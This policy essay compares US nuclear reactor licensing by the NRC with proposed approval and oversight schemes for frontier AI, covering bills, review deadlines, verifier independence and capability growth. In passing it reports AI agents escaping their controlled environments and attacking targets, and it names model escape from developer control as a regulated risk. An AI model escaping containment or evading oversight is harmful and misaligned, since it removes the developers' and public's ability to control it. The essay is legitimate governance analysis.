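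Reason (2026) reports that the projected price of NuScale's electricity rose from about $60 to $90 per megawatt-hour while the company waited for approval. Customers withdrew, and the project collapsed in 2023, the year the certification took effect. The magazine attributes the increase to financing costs, inflation and schedule risk. A faster NRC could have reduced the schedule risk and some of the financing costs, but not inflation.

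What happened to the reactors the NRC did license is stronger evidence. The agency granted combined licences for eight sites, but companies finished new reactors at only one, Vogtle. Cheap gas and the Fukushima accident had ended most of the other projects, and Vogtle's cost did not encourage companies to revive them. Gregory Jaczko, a former NRC chairman who opposes the current expansion, says nuclear power is "simply too expensive" and takes too long to deploy, according to Tech Brew's *AI's nuclear moment*.

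The NRC may still share some of the blame. The South Texas licence took more than eight years, long enough for the market to disappear, and safety requirements add construction costs that the agency's fees don't reflect. Slow licensing probably ended some already marginal projects. But "regulated to death" is an exaggeration, because the NRC approved the reactors at seven of the eight sites and they still never ran.

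A reader of the Roots of Progress newsletter argued that if the NRC were the main obstacle to nuclear power, companies would have built lightly regulated reactors on the Mexican side of the border and sold the power to Americans. But Mexico differs from the United States in too many other ways for this to be a good test, including its rules on who may own a nuclear plant.

Some opponents cite the NRC's predecessor, the AEC. A contributor to The Hill uses it as a warning against nationalising AI, and The Spectator Australia contrasts it with electricity, which never had a single federal department in charge. The example is awkward for them because the AEC is better known for promoting nuclear power than for holding it back.

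### The NRC as a precedent

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, a group that included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, made an early case for licensing AI in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They argued that because penalties come after the harm, governments might require a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and possibly another to develop it. They pointed to air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking, where companies need permission before they start.

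The proposal was more cautious than its critics suggest. Anderljung and colleagues would license only the highest-risk activities, and only where other regulation seemed inadequate. They thought licensing 2023 models could be excessive. They also warned that early rules might become outdated, that heavy burdens could slow safety research, and that a regulator without enough experts might fall under the industry's influence. Much of the disagreement with opponents is therefore about whether AI has become dangerous enough to justify licensing.

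David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, thinks AI companies already need to be much more careful. He resigned in October 2026, citing incidents since the start of summer in which AI agents escaped their controlled environments and attacked various targets, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*. He wants AI companies to copy the layered backups and slow planning of nuclear plants, so that one human mistake can't cause a disaster (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). OpenAI replied that it was tightening security and working more with outside testers.

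Robinson's lesson is about how to run a dangerous facility, and an opponent of AI licensing could agree with all of it. A company could adopt the lesson without any new licensing law, much as nuclear operators improved their own training and management after Three Mile Island.

Other supporters want to borrow parts of the nuclear system. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) take aircraft certification from the Federal Aviation Administration, staged testing from the FDA and accident prevention from the NRC. A nuclear company needs approval to build and to run a reactor, and the reactor must include features that prevent accidents. They suggest that the AI equivalents include cutting a model off from outside networks and preventing anyone from copying it out.

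Mark and Scher concede that agency procedure may be too slow for AI, but they say an AI scheme would have the "flexibility and agility that previous approval regimes lack". The NRC's experience gives little reason to expect this, since the agency took almost six years to write Part 53, its own set of flexible rules.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes hazard levels for AI, modelled on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities. It also proposes placing independent examiners inside companies, as is done at nuclear plants. It calls for federal agencies to publish the hazard levels within six months. Agencies might manage a rough first version in that time, but the NRC took about six years to get from the first draft of its safety goals to the final policy.

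AI companies have been inconsistent. *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy* argues that the people who repeatedly compare AI to nuclear danger resist rules much weaker than those nuclear operators follow. Altman, for example, endorsed the comparison with the NRC but said the European Union's AI Act would amount to "over-regulating".

A third group worries mainly about the public reaction to an accident. An essay published by Just Security and the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) warns that one large disaster could become "AI's Chernobyl moment", destroying trust and stalling innovation. It also opposes heavy-handed rules based on speculative fears. The nuclear record partly supports the warning, since the NRC tightened its requirements after Three Mile Island. But American utilities had cancelled dozens of reactor orders before that accident, so an AI industry could avoid disasters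 and still struggle with costs.

### Data centres and the pressure on the NRC

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, uses the NRC to show how an approval agency can weaken. In its main report on the subject, *Fission for Algorithms*, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) write that AI companies hope to get 5 to 50 gigawatts of additional nuclear power by 2028, but a large reactor produces about one gigawatt and often takes 10 to 20 years to develop. Since nobody can build the plants that quickly, the pressure to move faster falls on the safety rules.

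Guerra and Khlaaf object especially to reconsidering two principles of radiation protection. The first is the assumption that every dose, however small, adds proportionally to the risk of cancer. The second is the requirement that operators keep doses as low as reasonably achievable. They also criticise the use of generative AI to write licensing documents, and see a conflict of interest when AI companies invest in the reactor companies that would supply them.

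AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence* adds that the President put the NRC's rules under White House oversight and told the agency to consult the Departments of Defense and Energy about radiation limits. It says both departments have reasons to speed up AI and lack relevant experience with such limits. The claim about experience is unfair to the Department of Energy, which has set radiation rules for workers at its own nuclear sites for decades. The institute also describes the NRC before 2025 as shielded from political influence, but the 1998 budget threat contradicts this.

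AI's demand for power probably explains some of the current urgency, and EO 14300 names AI among the industries that nuclear energy could supply. But Congress was already demanding faster reviews in 2019, before data centres were a major reason for them. The three plants that have received construction permits since the order would together produce 965 megawatts, less than a fifth of the low end of what AI companies want, and one of them would belong to a chemical company.

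The institute's evidence is strongest on the pressure facing the nuclear regulator. Guerra and Khlaaf describe what looser rules may lead to, but evidence of pressure doesn't show that any approval was unsafe. Their account should still worry anyone designing an AI regulator, because AI companies have helped create pressure on an agency that doesn't regulate their models, and they would have much more at stake in the decisions of one that did.

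### What reviewers know about reactors and models

Reactor reviewers work with physics that both sides accept. They can calculate how heat and neutrons behave, and can often take a valve's failure rate from decades of maintenance records. For AI, by contrast, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) assume in *From Principles to Rules* that the risks are poorly understood and change fast, many safety practices are new, and regulators have limited expertise. They therefore recommend starting with broad principles and close oversight, and adding detailed rules as knowledge improves.

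The contrast is smaller than it looks, because nuclear licensing also began before anyone could calculate the risk of an accident well. As Guerra and Khlaaf recount, the first major attempt to do so appeared in 1975 and overlooked causes such as earthquakes and ageing equipment. By then the AEC had already issued many permits, relying on several layers of protection and requiring plants to withstand a set of assumed accidents.

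Reviewers can therefore still license a technology when the theory behind it is weak, but they need wide safety margins. For a reactor, a margin can be thicker concrete or an extra pump. The equivalent is harder to identify for a model that answers questions from the public. Mark and Scher suggest isolating the model from outside networks, but that works only until the company releases it.

AI reviewers have the advantage of being able to run tests quickly. A computer could put a model through 3,000 tests, the number needed to support a valve's failure rate of 1 in 1,000, in an afternoon. But if, to use made-up figures, one request in a million got a model to give dangerous help, the model would have a 99.7% chance of passing all 3,000 tests. If it then received 10 million requests a day, it would give dangerous help about ten times a day. Unlike a valve, the model would also face some users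 who deliberately search for requests that make it fail.

### Copies, thefts and updates

Unlike an unbuilt reactor, an AI model usually exists before anyone can test it for release. Anderljung and colleagues point out that someone could steal or leak it before then, or the company might already be using it internally. A licence that applies only at release would not cover these dangers, so they also consider licensing development. The closest nuclear comparison is a fuelled reactor waiting for permission to run.

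A reactor takes years to copy, but once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone can copy it with almost no effort, and a regulator can't recall the copies. A company that keeps a model on its own servers, however, can change or withdraw it within hours, while TVA can't easily replace the walls of a finished reactor. Postponing a safety question is therefore less risky for a model on the company's servers than for a reactor, and much riskier for a model that anyone can download.

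Frequent updates also affect what a regulator should license. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues for rules that cover large developers instead of particular models. Under nuclear law, the NRC both certifies reactor designs and examines the company, as it did at the South Texas Project. A reactor design can stay much the same for decades, so approving it once has lasting value. Approving an AI model may provide little assurance about the next version, which is a good reason to give the developer's practices more weight than the NRC gives a utility's.

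### Decades of data against months

An 18-month review equals 2.5% of the life of a reactor that runs for 60 years. The same review would take longer than the whole commercial life of an AI model that a company expects to replace after one year. The opponents' complaint about delay is therefore stronger for AI than it was for nuclear power, although a short commercial life doesn't make a dangerous model safer.

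The AI policy writer Dean Ball doubts that reviewers know what to ask for. In *What Should Be Done*, he argues that only real-world experience can show what good technical AI safety looks like. According to SmarterX, he thinks an officially voluntary 2026 federal testing programme has become compulsory licensing in practice. He would prefer independent auditors who check each company against its own safety framework.

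If Ball is right, a rule requiring proof before release calls for evidence that doesn't exist yet. Nuclear regulators faced the same problem with new designs and sometimes handled it by having reactors start at low power. Fermi 1, for example, began at a tiny fraction of full power. An AI developer can similarly release a model to a few users first. Some problems appear before release. Constantin reports that OpenAI shelved the launch of one of its Astra models around the time Robinson resigned, after the model failed the company's own safety tests.

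Once millions of people use an AI model, its common faults show up within days, far sooner than a reactor's would. But the company may replace the model before a rare disaster occurs. The NRC can learn from ten years of near misses because most of the plants that had them are still running with much the same equipment. A year of records from an AI model is weaker evidence about a successor that can do things the old one couldn't.

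## Review clocks and independence in proposed approval schemes for frontier AI

Anyone designing an approval scheme for frontier AI must decide, as Congress and the President did for the NRC, how long a review may take and what happens if it runs late. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious frontier AI bills in Congress by December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

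The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive of the three, but its July text sets out its deadlines in detail (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Trahan has since revised the bill, so some details below may have changed.

### Which models get reviewed

Most of the proposals use computing power as the trigger. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains that regulating models by their capabilities would be more direct, but these are often known only after a model has been trained or even released. The usual threshold is 10²⁶ calculations during training. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would also require Energy Department testing above a computing threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress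 would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

The FRONTIER Act adds financial tests. A developer above the computing threshold must hire a licensed independent verifier only if, over three years, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Developers in a middle tier, with at least $1 billion in spending and more than $50 million in revenue, need only a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety frameworks. A developer that spent $10 billion but had no revenue would fall into neither tier, however capable its model was, though the emergency powers would still cover it.

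The July text also lets the regulator raise these thresholds but not lower them. If better methods let a company train an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, only Congress could extend the rules to that model.

Daniel Carpenter, who studied the FDA's deadlines, and Carson Ezell argued in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that approval rules fit frontier AI poorly, partly because the product is hard to define. A drug is one molecule, but a developer can retrain a model, give it new tools or build it into another product.

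### When the clock starts

The most detailed approval scheme would begin before the model exists. Salvador (2024), in *Certified Safe*, adapts the process that the Federal Aviation Administration uses to certify aircraft:

1. Before training, the developer describes the model, its expected abilities and its security measures, and the regulator decides whether to authorise training.
2. During training, the regulator lists the requirements for release, and the developer plans an experiment to meet each one.
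3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a card that states how the company may deploy it and what safety measures must continue.

Much of the argument about what counts as evidence would be settled by the time the model was finished, just as reactor companies settle technical questions in advance through topical reports. The final check could then be short without being superficial. As with reactors, a headline review time that covered only the last two steps would leave out much of the work.

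Belfield would phase in the approval requirement. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs, then submit a structured argument that each run is acceptably safe, and eventually need permission to start. They might also need a second approval before release. If tests didn't show that the model was safe enough, the regulator could ask for more tests, more safeguards or further training instead of simply approving or refusing it.

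The current federal programme starts much later. According to Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, a 2026 executive order set up voluntary testing for 30 days before release and stated that it was not intended to create compulsory licensing. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI had already agreed to give the Commerce Department early access to their models.

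The July FRONTIER Act sets no review clock before release. The verifier must report at least every six months on how the developer manages catastrophic risks, including those from models it uses only internally, but a new model doesn't have to wait for the next report. Obernolte and Trahan present the bill as a way to protect the public "without slowing the innovation that keeps America competitive", according to a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the Senate for more, including mandatory independent audits and more examination of models before companies deploy them, internally or externally.

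### What happens when time runs out

A review deadline matters most when the reviewers miss it. The 1938 drug law gave the FDA 60 days to refuse a new drug, and if the agency did nothing, the company could start selling it. Congress extended the period to 180 days in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, as Salvador recounts, and also began to require the agency's approval before a drug could be sold. After that change, a slow review could delay a good drug but could no longer let a dangerous one onto the market by default.

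The NRC works like the second rule, since a reactor company still has no licence when its 18 months run out. The FRONTIER Act's emergency powers are closer to the first. If the Secretary of Commerce makes a preliminary determination that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary can issue a provisional order suspending its development, release or internal use, but the order soon lapses.

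If the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March, the developer has until 11 March to ask for a hearing. The Secretary then has 30 days, until 10 April, to hold the hearing and decide. The provisional order ends no later than 15 April, so if both sides use all their time, the Secretary has five days left to issue a final order, which needs a full written finding. If there is no final order by 15 April, the model can go back into use, and a second provisional order needs materially different facts. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times but must make a new finding each time.

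These limits are reasonable for an emergency power, because officials shouldn't be able to shut down a product indefinitely on a preliminary view. But the limits require the government to keep proving danger. They would be a poor model for ordinary approvals, where the company has the evidence and should have to show that its product is safe.

### Anthropic's leaked draft

A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would place a heavier burden on the government. The Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's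 control.

The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures for deaths and damage, so the main difference is who decides. Under that bill, the Secretary acts first, and a court can overturn a final order only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Under Anthropic's draft, the model would presumably stay in use until the court ruled. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm of blocking the model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

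The word "imminent" may matter as much as the court. Suppose evaluators think there is a 5% chance that a model will help someone kill thousands of people within two years. No reactor reviewer could find reasonable assurance of safety on such evidence, but a judge might well conclude that the risk isn't imminent.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to require government approval before foreign nationals could use two of Anthropic's models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026). Anthropic responded by blocking the models for everyone, and the government gave no public explanation, as the Cato Institute recounts. Requiring the government to convince a judge first would protect companies from restrictions like this. But a law could provide the same protection by letting the government act first and requiring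 it to justify itself in court within days.

An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft included "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). After the criticism, the company promised to rewrite the section that overrides state laws. Hashim is very critical of the draft but thinks parts of it improve on the FRONTIER Act, such as the provisions on company security and on models that escape containment.

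### Who pays the reviewer

Developers would hire their own evaluators under both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft. Anthropic's draft would let a developer pay the evaluator as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, and the FRONTIER Act has the same rule for its yearly audits. OpenAI also supports mandatory outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

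Reactor companies pay for their reviews too, so payment alone doesn't make a reviewer dependent. But they can't take their applications to another regulator. If an AI developer could consult five evaluators before hiring one, and each had an even chance of objecting to a doubtful model, the developer would have a 97% chance of finding at least one that didn't object.

The FRONTIER Act partly protects against this. The regulator licenses the verifiers, who must demonstrate their independence from the AI industry. The regulator must also revoke a verifier's licence if the models it verified turn out to be too risky, unless the verifier had reported the problem and the developer failed to fix it. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects they would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits.

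Licensing verifiers reduces the risk that AI developers will shop for a lenient one, but some risk remains because verifiers still need developers as customers. The government could instead collect the fees and assign a verifier to each developer. Developers would pay no more than before, and they could not reward a verifier for being lenient.

### Who can overrule the reviewer

If a verifier under the FRONTIER Act finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The verifier can't block a model itself, and the Secretary decides what to do. The Secretary appoints the Under Secretary who runs the programme and must consult them, but doesn't need their agreement.

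The July bill would provide less independence than the NRC has even now, with five commissioners voting on each reactor licence and the ACRS publishing its own advice. One politician, the Secretary, could ignore both the verifier and the Under Secretary. The Secretary would have to give written reasons for issuing an emergency order but not for declining to issue one, so declining would be easier.

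However, the bill would bar the President and other federal officials from restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. Other proposals would spread the power more widely. For instance, Representative Ted Lieu's bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

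The reviewers would also apply a different standard from the NRC, which may not consider cost when it decides what protection is adequate. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer has done enough if the expected benefits of its model outweigh the catastrophic risk. A verifier could therefore accept a more dangerous model because it was more useful. This comparison is defensible, but it gives an official who wants to approve a model an argument that no reactor applicant can use.

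### What the public gets to see

The July FRONTIER Act requires developers to publish each verifier's report within 30 days. Developers may remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security or public safety, but must describe and justify what they removed. The verifier sends the report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't negotiate changes to the final version before the government sees it. If state or federal officials think a developer has removed too much, they can ask the Under Secretary, who can read the full report, to check.

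The public's access depends heavily on that check, because the bill exempts the reports the government holds from freedom-of-information requests. The Secretary must publish final emergency orders but not provisional ones, so a model could become unavailable for up to 45 days while only the company and the congressional committees knew the official reason.

### Reviewing models that are soon out of date

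METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes with 50% success. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would grow by a factor of 2 to the power of *m*/3.6 over *m* months.

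| Period | Example | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Voluntary federal testing | 0.3 | 1.2 times |
| 45 days | Longest provisional order under the FRONTIER Act | 0.4 | 1.3 times |
| 90 days | Final order under the FRONTIER Act | 0.8 | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | Longest gap between a verifier's reports | 1.7 | 3.2 times |
| 18 months | The NRC's limit for a new reactor | 5 | 32 times |

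A model under review stays the same while newer models improve. METR found that public models can now do tasks of up to 27 hours, and five doublings during an 18-month review would raise that to 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work. The regulator would then be approving the 27-hour model when the developer might already be using the 864-hour one internally, and customers would have little interest in the approved model.

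A time horizon measures ability at software tasks rather than danger, so a 32-fold increase doesn't make a model 32 times as risky. The trend could also slow, particularly if compulsory reviews reduced the income that pays for new models. But even if the doubling time were twice as long, the time horizon of the newest models would grow almost sixfold during an 18-month review.

Long reviews would also pile up. Belfield expects regulation to concentrate on five to ten companies, each able to train a frontier model only once or twice a year, which makes at most 20 models a year. At that rate, a regulator would have one or two reviews open at a time if each took 30 days, and 30 if each took 18 months.

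A 30-day review avoids most of this, but the approval still goes out of date just as quickly. If a developer got approval in 30 days and then updated the model every month for a year and a half without another review, its customers could be using a model 32 times as capable as the one the regulator tested. The approval has to expire or cover only specified changes, however long the first review takes.

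Safety assurance therefore has to rely more on continuing oversight for AI than it does for reactors. Salvador's scheme keeps safety requirements in force after release. The FRONTIER Act requires a verifier to report within seven days if it decides that new information or abilities have made an earlier favourable finding invalid. That is quick enough if the verifier monitors closely enough to notice such changes.

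### Evaluators inside the companies

Two developers have already let outsiders observe their work from inside the company. Anthropic announced in October that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees' (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). It compared them to the government examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

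OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). It made agreements with four organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each working within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

If OpenAI used its right to request a delay and an evaluator agreed to hold a report for two months, the newest models would have time horizons about 1.5 times as long by the time the report came out. A warning about an upcoming model could then arrive after its release. But a delay is sometimes justified, for example to fix a security flaw before attackers can read about it. A fixed maximum delay, with an exception for urgent dangers, would protect both interests.

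The arrangements resemble the NRC's practice, after Three Mile Island, of stationing resident inspectors at every plant. Embedded evaluators can learn about a model before its release and see how the company uses it internally, which a 30-day test could easily miss. But a resident inspector works for an agency that can shut down the plant, while these evaluators can only report what they find. Their access is voluntary, so a company that disliked the reports could presumably end it.

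External safety auditing may not stay fully voluntary. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. If that requirement lasts, the terms Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated could become the starting point for other developers, so the details about redaction and delay deserve attention now.

### Short clocks or no clock

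Advocates of short review clocks can point out that delay does more harm in AI than in almost any other industry. A 30-day review takes up about 8% of the commercial life of a model that its developer expects to replace after a year. A long review would also hurt a small company with one model more than a large one with several. In *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, thezvi quotes a critic who warns that any system of prior approval would "concentrate power in the hands of regulators". Requiring regulators to decide by a deadline and give written reasons limits that power, because they can't punish a company by never deciding.

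The US Constitution may require something similar. In the film censorship case *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a censor must act within a brief, specified time and go to court to justify a ban. Whether this would apply to AI is unsettled. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, and that courts would probably uphold an approval scheme with proper procedures.

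The weakness of this case is that a short clock doesn't make the evidence arrive any sooner. If testers find something strange on day 28, automatic release at the deadline leaves the public to bear the risk. Even when missing the deadline doesn't mean approval, reviewers may hurry, as the studies of FDA deadlines suggest. Starting the review during training, as Salvador proposes, would relieve much of the pressure but not all of it, because some abilities will appear only in the finished model.

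The argument against a review clock is that some mistakes, such as publishing the weights of a dangerous model, are permanent, so reviewers should finish when they have enough evidence rather than on a set date. NuScale acknowledged its boron error three years into the NRC's review, and no one could have planned for that when setting a schedule.

A finished model, unlike an unbuilt reactor, can do harm during its review, because it can leak or its developer can use it internally to build the next model. A review that has no deadline and blocks only public release might make those dangers worse by keeping the most capable models where few outsiders can see them. The case for having no deadline is much stronger if the review also blocks internal use.

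The right review deadline also depends on how easily the developer can undo the release. A regulator could allow 30 days to review a limited release on the company's own servers, provided that embedded evaluators monitored the release and it could be stopped. For publishing the weights, the regulator could set a target date but require explicit approval, however long that took.
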